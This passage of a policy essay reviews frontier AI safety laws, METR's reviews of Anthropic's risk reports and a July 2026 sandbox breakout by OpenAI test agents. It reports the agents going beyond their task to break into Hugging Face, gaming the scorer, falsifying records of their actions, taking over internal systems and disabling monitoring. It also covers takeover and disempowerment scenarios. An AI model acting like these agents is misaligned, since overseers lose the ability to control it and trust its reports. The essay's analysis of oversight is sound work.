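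Requiring an assessment before Facebook entered the market is a less certain remedy. Facebook did not need to open an office or sign a contract to enter Myanmar, since people could visit the website, and in 2011 hardly anyone did. A better time to require one would have been before the company arranged for phones to come with its app, or before it introduced Free Basics in 2016, which gave people free access to Facebook and a few other sites. By then an assessor would have known about the 2012 violence, the Mandalay riots and the shortage of Burmese speakers.

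But Facebook already had most of this information because activists had provided it. An assessment that didn't require the company to act might have changed little, as happened with scam advertisements if the European Commission is right about Meta's four annual reports. A more useful condition would have barred the preinstalled app and Free Basics until Facebook had a working Burmese reporting form and enough reviewers to answer reports within, say, a day. Facebook could have met that condition in months. People who wanted cheap internet access would have had to wait, which is a real loss in a poor country but a temporary one.

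Somebody would also have had to enforce the condition. Myanmar's government was a poor candidate because its own military was spreading the hatred, and the government might have used power over moderation against the Rohingya and their defenders. The United States could have regulated Facebook as an American company, but only under a law that covered harm to people abroad.

Without such a law, Facebook's improvements after 2018 were largely voluntary, and it can reverse them. Just before the ICJ ruling, the Myanmar Internet Project's *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) still called on platforms for stronger moderation in Burmese and minority languages. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) reports that Facebook is cutting back its moderation while hatred of the Rohingya grows again, now helped by AI-generated videos. In October 2026, attackers threw petrol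 bombs at a Rohingya settlement in Johor, Malaysia, after two clips went viral on Facebook. Malaysia's communications regulator has acted quickly against other viral falsehoods, but by mid-November it had done nothing comparable about this campaign.

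## California and New York: transparency rules for catastrophic AI risk

When activists warned Facebook about Myanmar, no law required the company to assess the danger or tell a regulator. California now requires developers of frontier AI models to do both, and New York will from 1 January 2027. The two laws resemble the EU's rules on platform risk reports but address catastrophes that have not happened. A large developer must publish a safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, but neither state decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

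California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment brought the text close to California's, so the two laws define a frontier model, a large developer and a catastrophic risk in almost the same words.

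### What developers must publish and report

Both laws apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, defined as those with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies qualify in California, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The revenue test exempts small companies from those duties even if they build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged this in its findings and said it might need another law later.

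A large developer must publish a frontier AI framework describing how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it uses outside evaluators. The laws list these topics but leave the content to the company. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved.

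The duties also cover models that a company uses only internally. Platform law has little need for this rule, because a social network can't do much harm before it has users. But an AI model might help its developer's staff build the next model, or escape their control, before any customer has seen it. Large developers must therefore send the state a summary of these internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California lets the company choose the other schedule, while New York requires the state's agreement.

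| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who receives the reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovering it | 72 hours after concluding, or having good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
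| Whistleblower protection | For staff who work on the risk of such incidents | None in the Act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| First yearly public summary of incidents | 2027 | 2028 |

California gives AI developers 15 days to report an incident that may have killed people, unless more deaths are imminent. That is long by platform standards. The Take It Down Act, for example, gives websites 48 hours to remove an intimate image.

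New York also forbids a large developer to build or run a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, according to the New York State Senate's text. This requirement is weaker than a licence, because the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the state does not examine the model. A company that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. The Act is stronger in another respect, because the new office can add reporting requirements by regulation and charge its costs to the developers.

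Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, published that July by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the law will require a yearly independent audit of each large developer from 2028, the first such requirement in any state. An earlier draft of California's SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, to give the young industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. The final law does not require audits.

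### Which harms meet the threshold

To meet SB 53's threshold, a single incident must kill or seriously injure at least 51 people, or destroy property worth over $1 billion. The risk must be "material", but the law gives no minimum probability. A developer that puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10,000 therefore has to decide for itself whether that risk is material.

In the text from AGORA, an incident is catastrophic only if it is large enough and the model did one of three things: gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. For example, an attack on a port that caused $3 billion in damage would count if an AI agent carried it out on its own, but probably not if a criminal gang directed the model step by step, because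 people would be overseeing it.

The words "single incident" exclude harm that builds up across many events, such as a million small frauds. Legislators had a practical reason for this limit, since a threshold based on total harm could cover almost any product that enough people use, and developers would find it hard to know when they had reached it. As a result, these laws leave diffuse cumulative harm to other rules, however large the total becomes.

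The law also limits developers' use of the added-risk argument for open-weight models. A developer doesn't have to count the risk from information that people can already find elsewhere, unless the only other sources are AI models of the same general kind. A company therefore can't excuse dangerous instructions from its own model because a competitor's model gives them too.

### A fine of one-thousandth of the loss

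California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.1% of $1 billion, the smallest property loss that counts as catastrophic. It is about $19,600 per victim for a catastrophe with 51 victims, the smallest number that qualifies. New York's $3 million penalty for a repeated violation is 0.3% of the same property loss.

These comparisons are slightly unfair because the penalty is for a missing report, a false statement or a broken promise, and a company that caused a disaster would still face lawsuits from the victims. It is better to compare the penalty with what the company gains by breaking the rules. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and expects its next model to raise that by 5%. Its framework promises a test that would delay the release by a week. Skipping the test would bring in about $19 million in extra revenue, while the maximum penalty for a single violation is $1 million.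 Even if the company were certain to be caught, the fine alone would not deter it from skipping the test.

Platform penalties such as New Mexico's grew large because a fine applied to each of many violations. An AI developer publishes one framework and perhaps a few release reports a year, so there would be far fewer violations to fine. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by setting its maximum fine at 6% of turnover, which would be $30 million for a developer with $500 million in revenue.

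New York's original law allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. In both states, only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a developer that sells to banks and governments, a public case might still do more harm than the fine, depending on how its customers react.

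### What METR learned from Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, provides the best evidence of what disclosure can reveal, though it goes well beyond the summaries these laws require. The 186-page report covers misaligned models, AI that automates research and development, and chemical and biological weapons, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the first two parts.

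In its argument about misalignment, Anthropic judged the expected harm from misbehaviour it already knew about to be low, and thought it "very unlikely" that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour had gone unnoticed. It assessed reversible and irreversible threats separately, and thought its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe of either kind from the problems it knew about. If a model did have a hidden and pervasive problem, however, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that anything would prevent a catastrophe, so its argument depends heavily on being able to rule that problem out.

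Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report, which included material that Anthropic had left out of the public version. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes after hearing from the company.

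Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk as of July 2026. They reached this conclusion mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Limited capability is a good reason to think an existing model is safe, but a poor reason to expect the same of a stronger one.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. The second criticism is more serious. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and the developer's methods clear 95% of safe models but also 60% of dangerous ones. A reassuring report should then lower the reader's estimate only to about 6.6%.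 If the methods cleared just 5% of dangerous models, the same report should lower it to about 0.6%.

After seeing the withheld examples, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The examples did not overturn the main conclusion, which rested on the models' limited capabilities. But anyone who read only the public version would have trusted the monitoring too much, and monitoring will matter more as models improve.

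SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and they must keep the full text for five years. An ordinary reader can therefore see that something is missing but can't tell whether it would have been reassuring.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, including extensive non-public data, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a stronger reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, because publishing ways to speed up AI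 progress could itself increase the risk. METR could at least state when a redaction affected its findings, and it published a list of what it could and could not discuss.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows why a threshold matters as well as the overall level of risk. It agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The review was published on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it assessed.

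The public version also sounded more certain than the private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public AI had sped up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still thought the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may well have been accurate, but readers could not have known from it how close the estimate was to two.

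In May, METR (2026) had also found weaknesses in an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample and its wording. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and there was no public sign that the model had automated a key field.

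Better drafting would fix the miscounted answer, but not the larger problem. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. A company can report good scores on alignment tests, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to pass the tests. Cotra proposes publishing more of the underlying evidence so that researchers can work out a good standard before auditors try to enforce one. If that is right, Illinois may have auditors in place before there are good standards for them to apply.

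### The dismissals at OpenAI

Insiders supplied some of the most important evidence in the platform cases. Former Meta employees testified in New Mexico, and Amnesty relied on Frances Haugen's documents for its conclusions about Myanmar. Outside evaluators of AI also need insiders to explain what the data mean and point out what the company has left out.

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not describe the breach in detail, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

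The researchers dispute this. Korbak said the company told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the three wrote in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three also wrote that they feared the way OpenAI had talked about the dismissals was discouraging colleagues from disagreeing openly.

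The public evidence does not settle who is right. Both accounts may be partly true, since someone could break a confidentiality rule while trying to give an evaluator what it needed. OpenAI has good reason to control sensitive information, some of which might help attackers or competitors. But if a company can fire people over how they talk to its evaluator without having to explain what they did wrong, their colleagues will probably tell the evaluator less.

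SB 53 would help only partly in such a dispute. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the law, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. These provisions do not cover reports to outside evaluators, so they would not protect a researcher who told METR about a danger.

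Protection for the reports that the law covers is fairly strong. If the employee shows that a report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired the person anyway. This helps employees because the employer usually holds most of the evidence about its motives. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it a monthly update. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, as Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows, so New York employees must rely on other laws.

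Legislators could extend SB 53's protection to disclosures made to an evaluator the company has hired. They would need to limit it to evaluators who can keep secrets, but METR already works with material it must keep confidential.

### The case for disclosure

Supporters see these laws as a way to learn about a risk that governments do not yet understand well enough to regulate in detail. SB 53 attempts to put into law the recommendations of a 2025 expert report for California's governor, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. SB 53's legislative findings state that the main developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

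Anthropic's August report shows how much a developer can reveal. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* reviews its disclosures, including a case in which unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources. Anthropic also disclosed that its training had put grading pressure on the written reasoning that models produce before they answer, which safety researchers worry could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Few outsiders would have known to ask about either problem. Other developers can now check whether they have made the same mistakes, and a legislature can consider whether to prohibit them.

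The laws are also cheap. Suppose eight large developers each spent $10 million a year on compliance, or $80 million in total. That would be worth paying if it reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by at least 0.08 percentage points. Publication doesn't delay a release, so the public loses little if the danger turns out to be imaginary.

Brookings emphasizes that SB 53 turned a patchwork of voluntary commitments into duties with penalties. A company that broke a safety promise used to risk only embarrassment, but now the Attorney General can sue it. Outsiders can help by comparing a company's published framework with what it does, provided the framework makes commitments specific enough to check.

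### A published plan can still permit a dangerous release

Developers have a reason to avoid definite promises, because the law penalizes them for breaking the ones they make. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, accuses Anthropic of responding this way. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his criticism. Calvin argues that, alongside its main safety policy, the company wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that contains nothing binding on models it uses internally. He also objects that the latest version of the main policy dropped earlier commitments to slow down or stop if the company could not show that the risk was acceptable.

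Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. His argument has some merit, since a promise written for one generation of models may make little sense for the next. He also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. But if a developer can choose which of its policies the state enforces, it can exclude the ones it most wants to be free to change, and the law will offer the least protection there.

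A developer can also change its framework after adopting it, and has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could raise a danger threshold and, the next day, release a model that would have failed the old one. The summary released with the model might alert a careful reader, but the developer might not explain the change until weeks later. Public criticism might still persuade the company to withdraw a closed model, but by then thousands of people could have downloaded an open-weight one.

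A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still release a model recklessly. It could honestly report a 5% chance that the model will contribute to a catastrophe, publish the safeguards it has chosen and release the model the same day, as long as its framework permitted that level of risk. California would have to rely on customers, investors or the company's own employees to object strongly enough to stop it. Several bills in Congress would instead let the federal government block such a release.

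The incident reporting rules have a similar gap, because most of the events that trigger a report involve harm that has already occurred. Both states define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: theft of a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury, loss of control over a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Neither state's incident rules would therefore require a developer to report a theft of weights that had not yet hurt anyone. The fourth kind, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

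## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to. (Agents are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) The break-in was a near miss, because the damage was limited but the agents showed they could do much more. There is also an unusually detailed public record of how a company, outside investigators and a state government responded to the harm.

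### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Each agent was supposed to work alone. OpenAI also switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show the models' full ability.

Some of the exercises may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any of its models, and that those 198 made up 93% of the exercises the agents discussed with one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main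 aim seems to have been to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could pass exercises they couldn't solve.

The agents gained nothing from the break-in, because they had already worked out how to produce the right answers and OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they expected such a check. Some agents joined the attack even though they had noted that Hugging Face was outside their task.

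### From the first warning to the lawsuit

The early dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an earlier run of the same test, and they decide not to stop it |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal system, and they rebuild it |
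| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent broke in |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network starts an investigation, and staff begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main model involved |
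| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |
| 30 September | California's attorney general subpoenas OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues |

OpenAI therefore had three warnings in the about six weeks before the break-in. Each time, someone noticed part of the problem, but the tests continued or soon restarted. The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the agents' message board or understand its importance, although another team had seen messages in May. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

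Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own systems days before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The agents meanwhile carried on inside OpenAI's network, and by 19 July they had gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

### Why no report was due

No public account mentions a report to the state under SB 53's incident rules. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI did notify law enforcement and other authorities about the hack, a spokesperson told Bloomberg.

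The break-in caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, so it could count only as the law's fourth kind of critical safety incident, a model deceiving its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) wrote that the agents had arguably used deception, but public information in July did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found that they had. In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had successfully falsified part of the record of their own actions, though only on a small scale and to fool the automatic scorer. METR published this finding 16 days after Snow had ruled out a reporting duty.

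According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law's exception for tests designed to provoke deception covers OpenAI's test. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking within a sandbox, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Their reading seems better, but to be reportable, the incident must also demonstrate a "materially increased catastrophic risk", which they consider the hardest requirement to meet. They point out that officials may need a report to tell whether an incident shows such a risk. They would instead require reports of any incident likely to change what the government or the public believes about the danger.

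A reporting duty would not have made OpenAI act faster. A 15-day deadline running from 20 July would have expired on 4 August, and OpenAI went public on 21 July. But Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, and its investigators had found an OpenAI address in their evidence, so silence would have been risky. When a failure never leaves the developer's network, there is no outside victim to reveal it. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had told the public about only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If that is right, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed about a third of them.

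### What METR was allowed to investigate

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it about $400,000 worth of free model use.

METR's investigation focused on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. It left out the earlier incidents in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own network, and the company's response, so METR did not examine whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in May or June. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

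METR also acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage other companies from requesting one, a conflict any invited investigator would face. It said this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its findings. In an earlier blog post, METR had proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, ideally through independent researchers, The Decoder reported. An investigator with legal powers would not depend on invitations, and California could use its subpoena to pursue questions that METR had agreed not to examine.

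### The grounds of California's suit

Rob Bonta, the attorney general, relies on two legal grounds much older than frontier AI. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety while developing models that cheated on tasks and tried to deceive the systems monitoring them. The second is public nuisance. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta considers OpenAI's practices a nuisance because they could endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public.

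The nuisance claim is the more ambitious one because California is relying partly on harm that might happen, whereas children were already being harmed on a large scale when New Mexico's judge treated Meta as a nuisance. California can argue that the danger is more than speculation, because agents have already attacked one company and OpenAI has lost control of others many times. Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. This reply would help OpenAI if the court asks whether it was more careless than its competitors, but it also supports the claim that the attack was foreseeable.

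California wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices and the return of any profits from those practices. It also wants each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its business arm, to pay a penalty of $2,500 per violation. The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The penalties would come to $3.5 million if the court counted each of the 700 agents, or $5 billion if it counted a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled. The court orders may matter more than the penalties, since they could make OpenAI's voluntary improvements binding.

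### How the after-the-fact tools coped

The case met all five conditions for after-the-fact tools, though some only by luck. Hugging Face noticed the attack with help from its own AI tools, but a hospital or a small water company might not have noticed it.

Investigators traced the attack only four days after Hugging Face's announcement. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers, which kept records of their actions and reasoning. An open-weight model on a rented server might have left investigators no such records.

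OpenAI can pay for the damage. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, but reported no tampering with the public models and data on its site. The company is still in business and accepted OpenAI's help with its defences.

OpenAI also had time to correct course, because it could stop the tests and lock the model's weights away. But it did not find and shut down another version of the model until 29 July, four days after it had stopped all use of the main one.

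### Will smaller failures give enough warning?

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. On an optimistic view, serious AI failures will usually follow smaller ones like this, and people will learn from them in time. Part of the reason, according to Arnold and Llerena, is that real incidents can settle disputes that predictions cannot. Before July, a sceptic could dismiss escaping agents as a laboratory curiosity. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed similar breakouts within days, and companies had a specific failure to guard against.

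Another argument for optimism is that if near misses are much more common than catastrophes, one will probably come first. If near misses happen ten times a year on average and catastrophes once every ten years, the chance that a near miss comes first is 99%. But if people need two years to act on it, there is an 18% chance of a catastrophe in that time. The calculation also assumes that both rates stay the same, and more capable models could make catastrophes more common without producing more near misses first.

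The pessimistic view is that the world could recover from this incident because the agents had a narrow goal. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Yet the agents had gained enough access to do far more damage than they did. OpenAI also found little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. A system trying to avoid being shut down would have good reason to deceive those reviewers, and might cause no visible trouble until it was hard to stop.

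The lessons of a near miss also apply mostly to similar failures. Better sandboxes will help against agents that break out to cheat on a test, but not against a terrorist who uses a downloaded model to design a pathogen. That kind of misuse may come without a similar warning.

OpenAI's conduct before the break-in supports the pessimists more than anything the agents did. The company had already had three smaller incidents and had the expertise to understand them, but it kept testing. It reacted much more strongly once its agents had harmed another company and the public knew. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* notes that little about the hack was new and asks why this one got attention. A large part of the reason is probably that it had an outside victim. If so, incidents may bring change only after they have hurt someone, which leaves less margin for error than optimists assume.

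### What changed afterwards

OpenAI delayed some training, restricted internet access from its research systems and began building more isolated sandboxes. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to far more of its training and testing. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from 27 June, when the staff on duty apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

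That is an improvement, but it relies on monitoring that agents may learn to defeat. According to California's complaint, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Public institutions have mostly asked for more safety measures. On 4 September, three state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois called on AI companies to agree on a safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). Such a pact would again depend on the companies' consent. OpenAI itself urged California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

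California had considered a stricter law, SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Eight of the state's members of Congress called the concerns behind it "hypothetical", and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told Mission Local that it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. The law might not have prevented the incident, since OpenAI could already shut its tests down and its staff chose not to. An audit might have helped more than the shutdown requirement if the auditor had examined the sandbox or how staff passed on warnings.

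Warnings about social media platforms took much longer to produce a response than the break-in did. Facebook ignored years of warnings before the killings in Myanmar, and New Mexico sued Meta more than five years after the company's staff had identified the addictive features. California sued OpenAI less than four months after the company disclosed the break-in. The response to OpenAI was faster partly because the company was open about what had happened, whereas Meta had kept its research private.

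The two industries also had different reasons to resist. Meta earned money from the features that kept teenagers online, so heeding the warnings meant giving up revenue. OpenAI earned nothing from agents that escaped, and fixing its sandboxes mainly slowed its research. Its incentives would be more like Meta's if safety required holding back a profitable model. Some evidence suggests OpenAI would accept part of that loss. Fortune (2026) reported that in August it paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security. But OpenAI decided for itself which work to pause and when the new security was good enough.

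## AI catastrophe by accumulation

The break-in at Hugging Face had a date, a victim and a company whose computers the agents had used, but an AI catastrophe might have none of these if it built up over years from harms that people had learned to live with. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. The decisive route is one abrupt event, such as a superintelligent AI taking over the world's resources to pursue a badly chosen goal. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to absorb shocks and recover, until one more shock causes a permanent collapse.

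Kasirzadeh compares accumulative catastrophe with climate change, in which no single emission matters much but the total does. The survey *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adopts the same distinction and lists mass unemployment and concentration of power among the accumulative risks.

### How small harms can lead to a collapse

Kasirzadeh's argument draws on systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. A disturbance in one place, such as an error in a bank's trading software, spreads when other banks' software reacts to it and grows when those reactions set off more. Past some threshold the whole market can crash, even if the first error was no bigger than many earlier errors that did no harm.

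A simple model shows why the threshold matters. If each failure in a network causes half a further failure on average, one initial failure leads to about two in total before the failures stop. The total is ten if the average is 0.9, and 20 if it is 0.95. If the average exceeds one, a single failure can spread through the whole network. A new weakness that raises the average from 0.9 to 0.95 therefore adds ten failures. The same increase adds only about 0.2 when the average starts at 0.5, so someone who assessed the weakness early on could reasonably call it trivial.

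AI could weaken resilience by making many organisations depend on the same system. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, warns that entire sectors might rely on a few similar models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that humanity has historically been resilient because it has many parts that fail independently. If ten hospitals use unrelated systems, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day, the chance that all ten fail that day is one in a hundred billion billion. If all ten depend on one model with the same failure rate, the chance is 1%.

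Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulative AI assistants and fake videos have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

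The scenario shows how the harms could make one another worse, but its final shock is so large that it might devastate a healthy society too. A better test would be a shock that societies have survived, such as the blackout that hit about 50 million people in North America in 2003. If Kasirzadeh is right, a country whose people had already lost their savings and their trust in government could have a much harder time recovering from a similar blackout.

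### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow catastrophe that needs no final shock. It argues that institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears, and people have less power to insist on steering institutions. No AI has to seize control or even want to. Companies and governments keep choosing the cheaper or more capable option, and those that refuse fall behind.

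The argument also applies to culture. Ideologies that ruin their followers have usually died out with them, which has limited the harm ideologies can do. But AI systems could keep spreading such an ideology even if it had no human followers left.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative form, people may live comfortably while losing their say over the economy and government. In the absolute form, they struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI-run businesses can pay more for the same resources. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

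### From lost wages to lost influence

One chain of causes in the argument runs from employment to political power. Its five links have very different amounts of evidence behind them.

1. AI replaces most paid work. History gives little support for this link. Workers' share of US national income has stayed near 60% for over a century, despite repeated waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over particular tasks, whereas AI could outperform people at nearly all mental work, including any new jobs. That is plausible but still a forecast. Wages may also give poor warning, because in the simplified model they present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete.

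2. Governments come to depend on AI profits. This is mostly arithmetic if the first link holds. Take a country with an output of 100, of which 60 goes to wages taxed at 30% and 40 to profits taxed at 20%. Wages supply 69% of the revenue. If output doubles but wages fall to 20, the government collects 42 instead of 26, and only a seventh of it comes from wages.

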